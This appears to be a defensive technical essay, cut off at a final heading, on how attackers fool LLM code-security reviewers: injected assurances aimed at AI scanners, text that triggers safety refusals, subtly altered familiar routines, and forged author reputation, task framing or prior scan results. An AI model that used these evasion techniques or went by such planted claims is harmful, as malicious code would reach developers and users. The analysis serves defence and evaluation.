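# Defending LLM code security screening against attacks that exploit the model's confidence

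## How LLM code screening works and where confidence enters

Code screening means deciding whether a code change or software package is safe before anyone merges or installs it. Human reviewers and rule-based scanners have long done this work, and companies now also use large language models (LLMs) for it. The LLM that reads the code and gives the verdict is the reviewer model. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to its verdict being correct, either stated outright or inferred from its outputs. A reviewer model can be confident and wrong about code it can read perfectly well, and an attacker can deliberately try to cause such errors.

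One early attempt was a package named eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. It posed as a TypeScript version of a popular tool for checking code style. In version 1.2.1, Koi Security, a company that scans software packages, found a line of text assuring AI scanners that the code was legitimate. The program never executes the line, logs it or refers to it. The case is evidence that attackers have begun to write for reviewer models, but Koi does not know whether the text ever fooled a tool.

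The rest of the package was ordinary malware. Installing it started a script that collected the machine's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys, and sent them to the attacker. The package was presented as a style checker but contained no style rules. OpenSSF Package Analysis, an automated checking project, had flagged version 1.1.6 as malicious in February 2024, but npm left the package up and the vulnerability databases did not list the later versions. When Koi published its findings almost two years later, the package had been downloaded nearly 17,000 times.

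### From a code change to a verdict

A pull request is a contributor's proposal to change a shared codebase. The screening pipeline receives the changed lines, known as the diff, and the metadata, which is the text that accompanies the code, such as the author's name, the commit message and the description of the change. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, describes the system that screens nearly 10,000 pull requests a week at the monitoring company Datadog. The system extracts the diff, adds the author and the type of repository, and has a model classify the change as benign or malicious, with written reasons. It splits very large diffs into chunks and treats the whole change as malicious if the model classifies any chunk as malicious. It then alerts a security engineer to any malicious change.

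Some pipelines act on the verdict directly. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system in which up to seven specialised models review a change and a coordinator model combines their findings, then approves the change or blocks the merge. The rules lean towards approval, so a single warning in an otherwise clean change does not block it.

A reviewer model with tools can also open other files, search the repository or read the commit history, and this is where its confidence starts to matter. At Cloudflare, the coordinator drops findings that it judges to be false alarms, and reads the source code to check when it is uncertain. *From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, describes Datadog's later two-stage design. A cheap model reads every change. If it finds nothing suspicious, the pipeline accepts the change.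 Otherwise, the pipeline escalates the change to a stronger model with tools.

On the company's own test set of 690 diffs, the second stage raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86% and cut false alarms from 17 to 0. Those percentages correspond to 18 errors before and one after, so the one error that wasn't a false alarm was probably a missed harmful change in both cases. The second stage could not have caught it, because it receives only the changes that the first stage flags. Doutre and colleagues knew about this weakness and made the first stage more cautious. It still accepted web addresses that merely resembled Datadog's own until the team added a fixed list of lookalikes, which a program checks before the model reads anything.

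In both companies' designs, the closer check happens only when the model is uncertain, so a confident mistake gets no further review.

### Why the context should not move the verdict

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, write the reviewer as a function f(C, S). S is the code. C is the context, meaning the wording of the task plus whatever the prompt contains about the code, such as its author or the result of an earlier scan. The function returns 1 for vulnerable and 0 for safe. A sound reviewer should satisfy

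f(C₁, S) = f(C₂, S)

whenever C₁ and C₂ differ only in things that nobody has verified. A change of verdict caused by how unchanged code is presented is a framing effect.

The plainest reason for the condition is that a vulnerability is a property of what S does when it runs. A missing check is missing whoever left it out. There is also a reason from probability. By Bayes' rule, reading a piece of text should change the odds that a submission is harmful like this:

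odds after reading = odds before × P(text | harmful) / P(text | harmless)

An attacker can easily copy any reassuring sentence that an honest contributor would write. The sentence is then about as likely to appear in malicious code as in honest code, so it should not change the odds that the code is malicious. Attackers can also fake names. In the tj-actions breach, which Lamb and colleagues recount, the attacker's commit appeared to come from a well-known bot that updates dependencies.

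The word "unverified" matters because a detail the pipeline looks up itself, such as an account being a week old, is a fact from the platform and not a claim from the contributor. Datadog reasonably uses such facts, since its system judges intent as well as code. But a good record doesn't prove the code is safe. The tj-actions attacker, for example, pushed the commit with a valid access token that belonged to somebody else.

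### Four kinds of failure

Obfuscation, the oldest evasion method, scrambles or encodes code so that tools cannot tell what it does. But Cohen (2026) notes in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* that models are good at flagging a large scrambled block even when they cannot decode it.

Prompt injection means placing instructions to the model inside the material under review. The model receives its real instructions and the suspect file as one run of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Injected instructions also leave a trace, since legitimate code has little reason to contain text addressed to a scanner. Koi's engine flagged the npm package because it contained such text.

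An attacker can also make the model refuse to continue. Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, examined a June 2026 sample of the Shai-Hulud worm that opened with text meant to trigger models' safety filters. Claude's filter blocked the analysis in every mode, and Gemini's blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the whole file and reported the malware. In the blocked cases, the partial answers had already identified the suspicious code before the filter erased them. A pipeline that treats a refusal as "nothing found" can let the malware through, so it has to treat a refusal as a missing result and send the file to another check. SC Media's *mini shai hulud hades variant affects 23 pypi package versions* describes the same trick in Python packages and quotes researchers at the security company Socket, who say that static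 and behavioural rules still work against it.

The remaining failure, and the subject from here on, is confident misjudgement of readable code. The model reads every line and reaches the wrong conclusion, with no scrambled code, embedded instructions or refusal to explain the error. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reports something similar in a small pilot with one model, deepseek-chat. The pilot checked 1,257 claims the model made while predicting the output of short Python programs, and none of the 337 claims about program structure was wrong. Yet when the same model audited 30 pairs of C and C++ functions, each a vulnerable version and its repair, it judged only 10 pairs correctly. Its statements about individual lines were almost always right, and the errors were in what it left out and what it concluded.

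A confidence-exploiting attack is an input that leads the reviewer model to a confident but wrong verdict, even though the evidence is in plain view. The attack can exploit abstraction bias through the code or framing effects through the metadata. Abstraction bias is the tendency to infer what familiar-looking code does from its general form, without checking the details. The attacker's line in the npm package combines a command, which is prompt injection, with a plain claim that the code is safe. A filter that looks for commands may catch the command. The claim is harder to filter because honest contributors make such claims all the time, and an approval that rests on one looks the same as a correct approval.

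### Checks that do not depend on the model's judgement

Static analysis checks code against fixed rules without running it. A rule might flag any package that starts a script on installation, or trace whether text typed by a user can reach a database command unfiltered. The results don't depend on how familiar the code looks. However, Liu and Gao cite earlier research in which static analysers missed many real bugs, and in which false alarms were a main reason developers ignored them.

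Symbolic execution explores program paths with variables in place of concrete inputs. Along each path, it collects the conditions an input must meet, then uses a solver to check whether any input meets them and also causes harm. Suppose a program accepts a position i up to 10 in a list whose last position is 9. The only whole number that satisfies both i ≤ 10 and i > 9 is 10, and that input breaks the program. The method is difficult to scale because each independent branch can double the number of paths, so 30 branches can give more than a billion.

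A dynamic check runs the code in isolation and records what it does, such as which files it opens and which servers it contacts. For the npm package, a monitored installation could have revealed the outgoing connection regardless of the claims in the file's text. However, a dynamic check can only detect behaviour that occurs during the run, so malicious code passes if it does nothing harmful while being tested.

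### What to measure

The detection rate D is the share of harmful inputs that the reviewer flags, and the miss rate is the remainder. The false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Youden's J combines them:

J = D − F

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, scores scanners this way. Its example is a tool with D = 0.98 and F = 0.05, which gives J = 0.93. A tool that flags everything has D = 1 and F = 1, so J = 0, the same as for a tool that flags nothing.

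J does not account for how much more common harmless code is than harmful code. In *Mind the Gap*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) estimate that PyPI, the Python registry, has about 73 benign packages for every malicious one. If the tool in OWASP's example screened 100 malicious and 7,300 benign packages at the same rates, it would catch 98 of the malicious packages and raise 365 false alarms, so nearly four in five flags would be wrong.

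J can also barely change when an attacker benefits greatly. Shahriar and colleagues changed only the description of the author that preceded C and C++ functions. In one version of the test, LLaMA 3.3's detection rate differed by 45.85 points between the two descriptions and its false-alarm rate by 44.59, so J moved by little more than one point. The description changed how readily the model flagged code but hardly changed its ability to tell good code from bad. An attacker submitting a harmful change would care only about the detection rate, so evaluations need to report D and F separately.

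*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) points out that a reviewer may correctly block a harmful change but for the wrong reason. A developer who then fixes the reported problem leaves the real one in place.

High scores are also limited evidence of how well a model screens code when no attacker is trying to evade it. Ryan and colleagues tested 13 LLMs on Python packages, and the best, GPT-4.1, reached an F1 of about 0.99, a score that averages the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. But only 10 of the 103 packages were malicious, so a single miss would have lowered the detection rate by ten percentage points. The malicious packages came from an existing collection, and no attacker had adapted them to the models being tested.

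### The question to put to each defence

Robustness can only be judged against a specified attacker. Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026), in *SEVRA-BENCH*, assume an attacker with contributor access who writes both the code change and the text around it, and who can act only through the interface that the reviewer also sees. An adaptive attacker also adjusts the input after seeing how a reviewer or defence responds. In experiments that Liu and Gao summarise, blunt attempts could backfire by raising suspicion, while iterative refinement hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from production pipelines.

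The false-alarm rate needs a limit too, because any defence can catch more attacks by flagging more changes. Datadog's first prototypes had a rate above 10%. On 10,000 changes a week, nearly all of them harmless, that means about 1,000 false alerts. Lamb and colleagues report that six months of work brought the rate below 0.03%, or about three a week. This is the company's own figure, and its test set of hundreds of changes is too small to establish a rate that low.

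A Cloudflare review costs $1.19 on average and takes a median of 3 minutes 39 seconds. Doutre and colleagues estimate that screening a median-size npm package costs 2.5 cents, assuming 95% of packages stop at the cheap first stage. If their pipeline no longer relied on the first model's confidence and sent every such package to the stronger model, the cost would be about 19 cents each by their figures, more than seven times as much.

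Evaluating a defence means setting limits on its false-alarm rate and its cost per code change, then measuring how low a specified attacker can push its detection rate.

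## Why models misread familiar code

Programmers often write the same small routines for jobs such as sorting a list, finding prime numbers or checking whether a character is a vowel. A model's training data contains many versions of each, so the model can usually identify what a routine does from its general form. Abstraction bias causes an error when the model relies on that form even though a detail in this version changes the result.

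Bernstein, Beste and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know This Function*, illustrate the bias with a vowel test in Python:

```
def is_vowel(c):
    return c in "aeioAEIOU"
```

The function takes a character and returns True if it appears in the quoted list. A correct list would hold ten characters, the five vowels in lower and upper case. This one is missing the lower-case u, so the function returns False for "u".

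A model that misreads the function identifies it as a vowel test, which would normally return True for every vowel. It then answers True for "u" without checking the nine characters in the list.

Let P be the familiar routine and P′ the altered version. Write run(P) for the result of executing a routine and M(P) for the result the model predicts. The model misreads P′ in this way when

run(P′) ≠ run(P) but M(P′) = M(P)

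For the vowel test and the letter "u", run(P) is True and run(P′) is False, but the model predicts True both times.

Bernstein and colleagues trace the error to training. In their account, a model that has read many implementations of an algorithm learns to associate the code's appearance with its purpose. When the model sees a familiar layout, they argue, it recalls the purpose instead of working through the lines. They cite earlier research in which models did well on problems that resembled their training data and much worse on slightly changed versions. But they tested commercial models from the outside, so they could observe only that the models answered as if they recalled the routine's purpose, not the recall itself.

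### Fifty programs and ten altered routines

For the main experiment, Bernstein and colleagues had LLMs write 50 Python programs for jobs such as validating data, classifying items and processing text. The researchers left out programs that the models often got wrong even in their original form. Each model then predicted the programs' outputs, and could write out its reasoning first. The researchers ran the programs to get the correct answers.

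Adding an altered routine could lower accuracy simply because it makes the program longer and the model may be bad at working out what a routine such as sorting produces. To test for this, the researchers also added the unaltered routine to each program. If the extra code were the problem, accuracy would fall in this control too. The program's real output stayed the same in every version.

The researchers tried each of ten altered routines in each of the 50 programs and ran every combination ten times, because a model's answer to the same question can vary. That makes 5,000 predictions on altered code for each model. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

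| Language and model | Clean program | Unaltered routine added | Altered routine added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, GPT-4o | 90.8% | 93.5% | 8.9% |
| Python, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3% | 77.2% | 17.1% |
| Python, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.2% | 88.2% | 24.1% |
| Python, average | 89.1% | 86.3% | 16.7% |
| C, average | 70.9% | 79.5% | 24.6% |
| Rust, average | 77.7% | 78.9% | 19.3% |
| Go, average | 85.1% | 79.0% | 21.8% |

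In Python, adding the unaltered routine caused a drop of 2.8 percentage points on average, and altering it caused a further drop of 69.6. The extra code therefore explains very little of the total drop.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how often the models read the decisive detail. It assumes that a model either works through the routine or recalls its purpose, and that both methods are equally accurate on the unaltered routine. Recall gives the wrong answer for an altered routine, so the model can be right only when it works through the code. On these assumptions, the models work through the code in about 19% of cases (16.7 / 86.3). The share is just under 10% for GPT-4o and 27% for Gemini. The estimate also assumes that the altered version is no harder to work through than the original, which the control cannot establish.

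The models misread five out of six altered routines in this test, but that rate can't be assumed to hold in general. The researchers used the first ten routines they had found to mislead GPT-4o, so its very low score was expected. The scores for Claude and Gemini are more informative, because the routines weren't chosen to mislead those models, and both still did badly on most of them. All 5,000 predictions per model rest on the same ten routines, and a different ten could give a noticeably different average.

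Bernstein and colleagues translated the routines by hand into C, Rust and Go, adapting the code to each language's conventions. The altered versions still misled all three models, so the models can't have been reacting only to memorised Python snippets. Results varied widely. In Rust, for example, Claude predicted 9.2% of outputs correctly and Gemini 36.4%.

Claude predicted 62.0% of the clean C programs correctly but 80.3% of those with the unaltered routine added, which is odd because extra code shouldn't make a program easier to predict. Differences of ten or twenty points between models or languages may therefore mean little. The average gap between unaltered and altered routines is about 55 points or more in every language, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

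Searching for a list of known dangerous routines would catch those routines but miss new ones. The researchers made 1,000 attempts to find more and got 81 working examples in one setting and 88 in another, with no sign that new examples were running out. Routines resembling textbook algorithms and routines resembling code from real projects turned up at similar rates.

### How much the names matter

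The name is_vowel describes what the function is supposed to do, so a model might be relying on the name rather than the form of the code. Bernstein and colleagues tested this by replacing every name in the added routine with random characters. They report that the attack success rate rose from 11.7% to 18.9%.

Taken literally, those percentages contradict the main experiment. They would mean that altered routines misled the models in fewer than one case in five, when the Python average was more than four in five. Elsewhere in the paper, "success rate" means how often the model's answer matches the program's real output. The percentages fit the other results only if they also measure the model's accuracy.

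On that reading, random names made the models slightly better at altered routines and slightly worse at unaltered ones, where accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.6%. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of routine shrank from 83.5 points to 68.7, so the names account for less than a fifth of the effect. The rest remains when the model has only the routine's structure to go on. Models also still misread the vowel test when all its names are randomised.

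### Reasoning models

A reasoning model works through many intermediate steps before it answers, which gives it more chances to notice a missing letter. In the August 2025 version of the paper, Bernstein and colleagues tried their altered routines on three such models: OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models caught most of them, but one altered version of a common arithmetic routine misled all three, and average accuracy on it fell from 100% to 13%. Gemini did best with 20%, and Claude got every prediction wrong. The researchers called these tests exploratory, and one routine is too few to estimate how often reasoning models fail.

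Later results were worse for reasoning models. When Bernstein and colleagues revised the paper in December 2025, they claimed in the abstract that the attack was effective against reasoning models too. In the slides for their talk at NDSS 2026, a security conference, they report that the routines that mislead ordinary models do not easily mislead strong reasoning models. But altered routines produced by a reasoning model cut the accuracy of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 with extended thinking from 97.8% to 29.0%. On this harder material, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 14.0%.

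Reasoning therefore helps, since the newer models were right about twice as often as the older ones, but they were still wrong in 71% of cases. The August 2025 results were good partly because GPT-4o had produced the routines, and an attacker could use a stronger model. As in the main experiment, though, the researchers kept routines that had already proved misleading, so 71% is not the error rate for altered code in general.

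The slides also cover two coding assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, both running GPT-5. Bernstein and colleagues tested them on 50 popular code repositories and report that the attack's highest success rate was 97%. The assistants could have run the code to check their reading, but the researchers say that confidence in the familiar routine masked the need to do so.

### How far the results apply to code screening

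In the main experiment, models predicted what a program outputs rather than judging whether a change is safe to accept. One slide labels the 16.7% average as "detection", but the figure is the share of outputs predicted correctly. The experiment had no malicious programs to flag or harmless ones to clear, so it doesn't provide a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

A reviewer model that misunderstands a program may credit it with a safety check that never takes effect, or overlook an operation that does run. But a reviewer can reject a change without predicting its exact output, for instance because the change contacts an unknown server. A reviewer looking for defects may also read more closely than a model asked for an output, although the models averaged only 16.7% accuracy when warned about the attack.

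How much an altered routine misleads a model also depends heavily on the task. Bernstein and colleagues asked the same three models to rewrite the Python programs so that they looked like another developer's work but did the same thing. The models succeeded 84.3% of the time with the unaltered routine and 49.7% with the altered one. GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy when predicting Python outputs, but its success rate at rewriting fell least, from 86.1% to 71.9%. Claude's fell from 82.0% to 31.5%. A model can copy a detail into a rewritten program without understanding it, which may explain why rewriting was less affected overall than predicting outputs.

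In another test, the models had to summarise web pages from their source code. Average accuracy fell from 65.5% to 12.0%, because the summaries included text that a visitor to the page would never see. The misreading therefore affects more than output prediction. But a model that does worst on one task can do best on another, so these results don't show how often a particular reviewer model would miss malicious code.

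The August 2025 version also assumes a reviewer that runs no code and does not use a reasoning model, on the grounds that both are slow and expensive. This assumption is reasonable for a cheap first stage that reads every change, but less so for a stronger second stage with tools. The results on reasoning models and coding assistants are more relevant to that second stage.

The main models tested are also old. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024 and Gemini 2.0 Flash from early 2025. No known retest covers models released in 2026. Promptfoo's *Familiar Pattern Analysis Hijack* (2026), an entry in the testing-tool maker's catalogue of LLM weaknesses, lists no independent reproduction on any model. The reasoning models of 2025 improved on the older ones, so further progress is plausible, but a company that screens code with a newer model would have to measure that model's error rate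 itself.

### Does confidence in the routine's identity cause the error?

Some routines mislead models far more easily than others. Bernstein and colleagues found that models were highly prone to misreading altered vowel tests and prime tests, whereas routines that approximate π were often hard to alter in a way that misled models. They suggest that the error depends on how sure the model is of which routine it is looking at, not on how simple the code is. They leave open which routines are most at risk and why.

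The best defence depends on what causes the error. If the model misreads routines because they are simple, an ordinary program could pick out the risky ones by measuring their length or counting their branches. If the model misreads them because it is confident that it recognises them, it is least reliable on the code it is most confident about. A pipeline that sends only uncertain cases to a closer check would then let these errors through.

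Some evidence favours the identity explanation. The researchers took the alteration that had misled the reasoning models in the original arithmetic routine and tried it in other functions, but did not find that it worked there. The change was the same, so something about the original routine must have helped to hide it. The test with random names also fits, since removing clues to a routine's identity made the models better at reading altered versions. But that improvement was small, and the search through other functions was informal.

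More seriously, the study never measured confidence. The researchers inferred it from the wrong answers, so it isn't independent evidence of what caused them. A direct test would have the model name each routine in a large, unaltered set of varying length and state the probability that the name is right. The researchers would then alter the routines and count the model's errors. If Bernstein and colleagues are right, then among routines of similar length, the model should make more errors on those it named more confidently.

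Such a test should also include unfamiliar routines, which the original control lacked. A model gets the right answer for an unaltered routine whether it reads the code or recalls the purpose, but it may fail on an altered one because it relied on recall or because the detail is hard to see. Models process text in chunks that often span several characters, so a single missing letter may be hard to spot in any list. For example, the test could include a function that checks whether a character is in the list "bdfkBDFKM", with a question about lower-case m. This list has the same gap as the vowel test but no well-known purpose. A model that answers correctly here but wrongly for the vowels is being misled by familiarity. If it gets both wrong, it probably has trouble reading the letters.

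The π example has another possible explanation. Whether u is a vowel is common knowledge, so a model that recognises the vowel test can answer without tracing the code. The output of a π routine depends on how many steps it takes, so a model that recognises the routine still has to calculate the result and may detect the alteration while doing so. Researchers could separate the two explanations by using routines that a model identifies with near certainty but whose results it must calculate, such as a standard checksum of a random number. If confidence about a routine's identity is enough to cause the error, models should overlook alterations to those routines about as often as they overlook the missing u.

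## How claims about code change the verdict

Altering a routine can mislead a model, and so can a claim that comes with the code, even if no line changes. Shahriar and colleagues tested three kinds of claim, each linked to a bias that psychologists first described in people.

The halo effect is the tendency to let one good impression of someone influence other judgements of them. In a 1920 study that Shahriar and colleagues cite, officers rated good-looking soldiers as more intelligent and dependable. A reviewer model shows a halo effect when it judges code more leniently because of the author's reputation.

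Framing is the way someone describes a task or choice. People often respond differently to the same facts when the description stresses a loss rather than a gain. Similarly, a reviewer model may flag less code when its task description stresses the value of clearing safe code rather than the harm of missing a flaw.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first information received. In one experiment, people who saw the random number 65 estimated that African countries made up 45% of the United Nations, while those who saw 10 estimated 25%. For a reviewer model, the anchor is an earlier verdict on the code, such as a scan result.

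All three are framing effects in the broad sense used so far, because they change the verdict without changing the code. Shahriar and colleagues use "framing" only for descriptions of the task, and their framing figures cover only those descriptions.

### Eight models and three languages

The researchers wrote a reassuring and an alarming version of each kind of claim, with two variants of each pair. Eight models judged the same functions under every version and under a neutral instruction. The C and C++ set had 435 vulnerable functions and their 435 repaired counterparts. The 1,242 Java and 970 Python functions were all vulnerable, so the researchers could measure detection rates on them but not false-alarm rates.

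Shahriar and colleagues measure a model's susceptibility as

susceptibility = |D(alarming) − D(reassuring)| / D(neutral)

where D is the detection rate. Averaged over models, languages and variants, susceptibility was 18.4% for the author's reputation, 33.2% for framing and 23.5% for an earlier verdict.

These susceptibility percentages are the gap between the detection rates under the alarming and reassuring descriptions, divided by the rate under the neutral instruction. They are not the share of vulnerabilities that a reassuring claim hides, and a high figure can reflect a weak reviewer as much as a large shift. LLaMA 4, for example, detected 90.3% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions under one alarming description of the task, 54.0% under its reassuring counterpart and 91.3% under the neutral instruction, which gives a gap of 36.3 points and a susceptibility of 40%. DeepSeek V3.1 had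 a gap of only 19.8 points on the same test, but its susceptibility was 61% because it detected just 32.6% under the neutral instruction.

The gap also includes both the drop in detection after reassurance and the rise after alarm, but only the drop helps an attacker. In one variant of the framing test, reassurance lowered detection by 25.4 points on average, while alarm left it almost unchanged. In the other variant, reassurance lowered detection by only 3.5 points, and alarm raised it by 16.1.

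Every model flagged more vulnerable code after an alarming description of the task than after a reassuring one. The code author's reputation had less predictable effects. The five open-source models and Gemini 2.5 Pro were generally more lenient with prestigious authors, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly stricter with them, and GPT 5.2 changed direction between variants. GPT 5.2's detection rate also fell 9 points after a claim that an earlier analysis had found the code vulnerable. Shahriar and colleagues could not explain these reversals. An attacker who doesn't know which model screens the code can't be sure that a claim of expertise will help.

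The researchers argue that the small average effect for Claude hides two opposing effects. In one variant, Claude missed 12 vulnerabilities only when the author was prestigious and 15 only when the author was junior. But a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and such random changes would produce much the same pattern. The difference between 12 and 15 was not statistically significant.

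*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) provides separate evidence for anchoring. Information about earlier evaluations shifted the scores that seven of eight models gave. The effect was weaker and more varied in code review than in creative writing, factual questions or summaries.

Some flaws are recognisable on sight, such as code that releases the same memory twice. Others require the reviewer to follow values through the function, such as a division whose divisor can become zero. Shahriar and colleagues found larger effects on the second kind. The average gap for the author's reputation was 17.0 points on flaws that require reasoning and 8.6 on recognisable ones, and the gap for an earlier verdict was 16.8 and 10.5 respectively. They suggest that the model is less sure about flaws it has to reason out, so even a weak influence can change its verdict. The more effective of the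 two reassuring task descriptions reduced detection of both kinds almost equally, so being recognisable protects a flaw only partly from being missed.

The researchers also added forged metadata to a simulated review tool. The metadata turned 97% of LLaMA 3.3's correct flags into verdicts of "safe", 33% of GPT 5.2's and 16% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. These rates probably overstate the effect somewhat, because they count only functions that the model had flagged the first time, and it would fail to flag some of those again even without a false claim. A control with honest metadata would have shown how many flags are lost this way.

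### Willingness to flag and ability to discriminate

In a simple picture, the reviewer model gives each piece of code a suspicion score and flags the code if the score passes a threshold. The threshold determines how readily the model flags code, while its ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code depends on how far apart their scores are. A reassuring claim could raise the threshold without affecting that ability.

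Shahriar and colleagues think this is mostly what happens. Across 48 combinations of model, claim and variant, each one-point rise in detection came with a rise of about one point in false alarms. They use the same result to answer the objection that a reviewer has good reason to look harder at a beginner's code, because looking harder should find more real flaws without also flagging more repaired functions. When GPT 5.2 changed its verdict on nine vulnerable functions from safe to vulnerable, it named the actual vulnerability in only two.

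However, even under the neutral instruction, the models had little ability to tell vulnerable functions from repaired ones. Youden's J (detection rate minus false-alarm rate) ranged from about −1.5 points for Mistral to about 12 for Gemini. Anything that makes such a model flag more functions will raise both rates together, so the result is weak evidence about reviewers that discriminate well. The researchers also limited each explanation to ten words, which may have made the models worse at the task.

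*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on whole files. Six models each checked 247 vulnerable files and 250 patched ones from real projects under five framings, for a total of 14,910 queries. One framing was neutral, two suggested or asserted that the code had a vulnerability, and two suggested or asserted that it did not. The table compares the neutral framing with the strongest assurance of safety. The false-alarm rate is the share of patched files that the model flagged, and J is in percentage points.

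| Model | Detection, neutral | False alarms, neutral | J, neutral | Detection, assured | False alarms, assured | J, assured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 96.8% | 0.4 | 3.6% | 2.0% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% | 2.7 | 79.4% | 66.4% | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 1.6 | 53.8% | 49.2% | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% | 0.0 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.3 |
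| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 1.7 | 75.5% | 54.9% | 20.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 7.7 | 88.8% | 71.2% | 17.6 |

GPT-4o-mini looked like an excellent detector under the neutral framing only because it flagged almost every file, patched or not. When the framing changed, it flagged almost none, and its J was close to zero in both cases.

Opus 4.5 held up best. Its detection rate fell by 6.9 points, which was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. But its false-alarm rate fell by 16.8 points, which was significant, so the assurance did affect its verdicts.

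Oddly, J rose for every model, as if a false assurance made them better reviewers. Most of the rise for Opus can come from the threshold alone. A model that flags almost everything has a low J whatever its ability. Signal detection theory separates ability from willingness to flag with

d′ = z(D) − z(F)

where F is the false-alarm rate and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. The measure assumes that the scores of vulnerable and patched files follow bell curves of equal width. For Opus, d′ was 0.54 under the neutral framing and 0.66 under the assurance. If d′ had stayed at 0.54 while the threshold moved far enough to lower detection to 88.8%, J would have risen from 7.7 to about 14. The remaining 4 points or so are within the sampling error for sets of this size.

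The false-alarm rates are also upper limits, because a patched file may still contain a vulnerability other than the one the patch fixed. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked 240 flagged patched files by hand and found that a quarter of the flags were for other real bugs. For Opus 4.5, the share was 57.5%. Its true false-alarm rate could be less than half of the 88.0% in the table, although this estimate is based on only about 40 files.

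The detection rates have the opposite problem, since a model can flag a vulnerable file for the wrong reason. Two of the researchers read the explanation behind every flag on a vulnerable file. Opus named the actual vulnerability in 54.0% of its explanations under the neutral framing and 61.5% under the assurance. Multiplying these figures by the detection rates shows that Opus named the real flaw in about 52% of all vulnerable files under the neutral framing and 55% under the assurance. For Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives 41% and 44%.

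On balance, the only flags these two models lost under the assurance were ones with a wrong explanation. That loss still matters if the pipeline blocks every flagged change, because the block stops the attacker even when the explanation is wrong. GPT-4o-mini also lost correctly explained flags, and under the assurance it correctly explained only 8 of the 247 vulnerabilities.

A shift in the model's threshold for flagging code doesn't fully explain how claims change its verdicts. If it did, a false alarm should move verdicts about as far as a false assurance. Liu and Gao tested this with notes that looked like static analyser output. Some falsely stated that a safety check was present, and others falsely stated that it was missing. The researchers compared each false note with a true note about the same operation, so that any difference in verdicts came from whether the note was true rather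 than from the presence of a note.

False assurances lowered deepseek-chat's detection rate by 11 points, and that of four of seven further models by 13 to 19. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models often looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. In a repeat with seven new models, false assurances moved verdicts towards the claim by 16 points more than false alarms did (95% confidence interval 10 to 24). The size of this gap depends on how much a model flags without any claim, since false alarms can't make a model flag much more if it already flags almost everything. Even so, the result suggests that a claim also affects what a model checks, and that models check reassuring claims less.

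### Two studies with smaller effects

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, added code comments that falsely claimed the code was safe and found no significant effect on any of eight models. He wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability, and prepared versions that differed only in their comments. He mainly compared programs with no comments to the same programs with misleading ones.

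Claude Opus 4.6 detected 95% of the vulnerabilities when the code had no comments and 94% when it did. GPT-5.2's detection rate fell by about one percentage point, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's didn't change. Among the open-source models, Llama 3.3's rate fell by one point, while Qwen 2.5's rose by two and DeepSeek-Coder-V2's rose by five. Detection was higher on the 30 programs tested with more elaborate false comments, but Thornton found that those programs were easier to begin with.

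The evidence for "no effect" is stronger for some models than for others. Opus changed its answer on only one program. Llama lost 12 detections and gained 11. With 100 programs, a rough 95% interval for its true loss runs from −8 to +10 points, so the study rules out a collapse in Llama's detection rate but not a loss of several points.

Thornton also counted a vulnerability as detected if the response contained a suitable keyword, so a model could score a success by repeating the vulnerability's name from the comment while calling the code safe. He found one such case among 14 responses to the elaborate comments, too small a sample to show how often this happens. He didn't measure false alarms, so the study can't show whether the comments changed how often the models flagged safe code.

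Cloudflare (2026) studied malicious scripts rather than vulnerable ones. In March 2026, its researchers found a script on its platform with thousands of lines of comments written to convince AI reviewers that it was harmless. They added varying numbers of similar comments to 100 scripts that Cloudflare had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, then had seven unnamed models classify them. Cloudflare calls the comments prompt injection, but the ones it found are mostly claims about the code rather than instructions.

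With 20 comments, detection rose for four models, fell for two and stayed the same for one. The largest fall was from 90% to 67%, in one of the cheaper models. In another cheap model, detection rose from 65% to 75%, and reached 91% with 1,000 comments. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven models flagged more scripts than with none. Average detection across all seven was 68% with no comments, 67% with 20 and 75% with 1,000.

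The set contained no harmless scripts, so a model that flagged more scripts may have detected the deception, or it may flag any script that contains many assurances, including an honest developer's over-documented script.

Cloudflare also reports that detection fell from 67.3% to 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the script, and calls this a bypass zone. Script size probably explains most of that fall. Comments make up a tiny share mainly in very large scripts, and the models detected only 17.6% of scripts above 3 MB even with no added comments. Within each size group, adding comments changed detection by at most about 7 points. Weighted by the number of scripts in each group, the average detection rate was 67% with no added comments, 65% with one and 67% with 20.

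### Why the results differ

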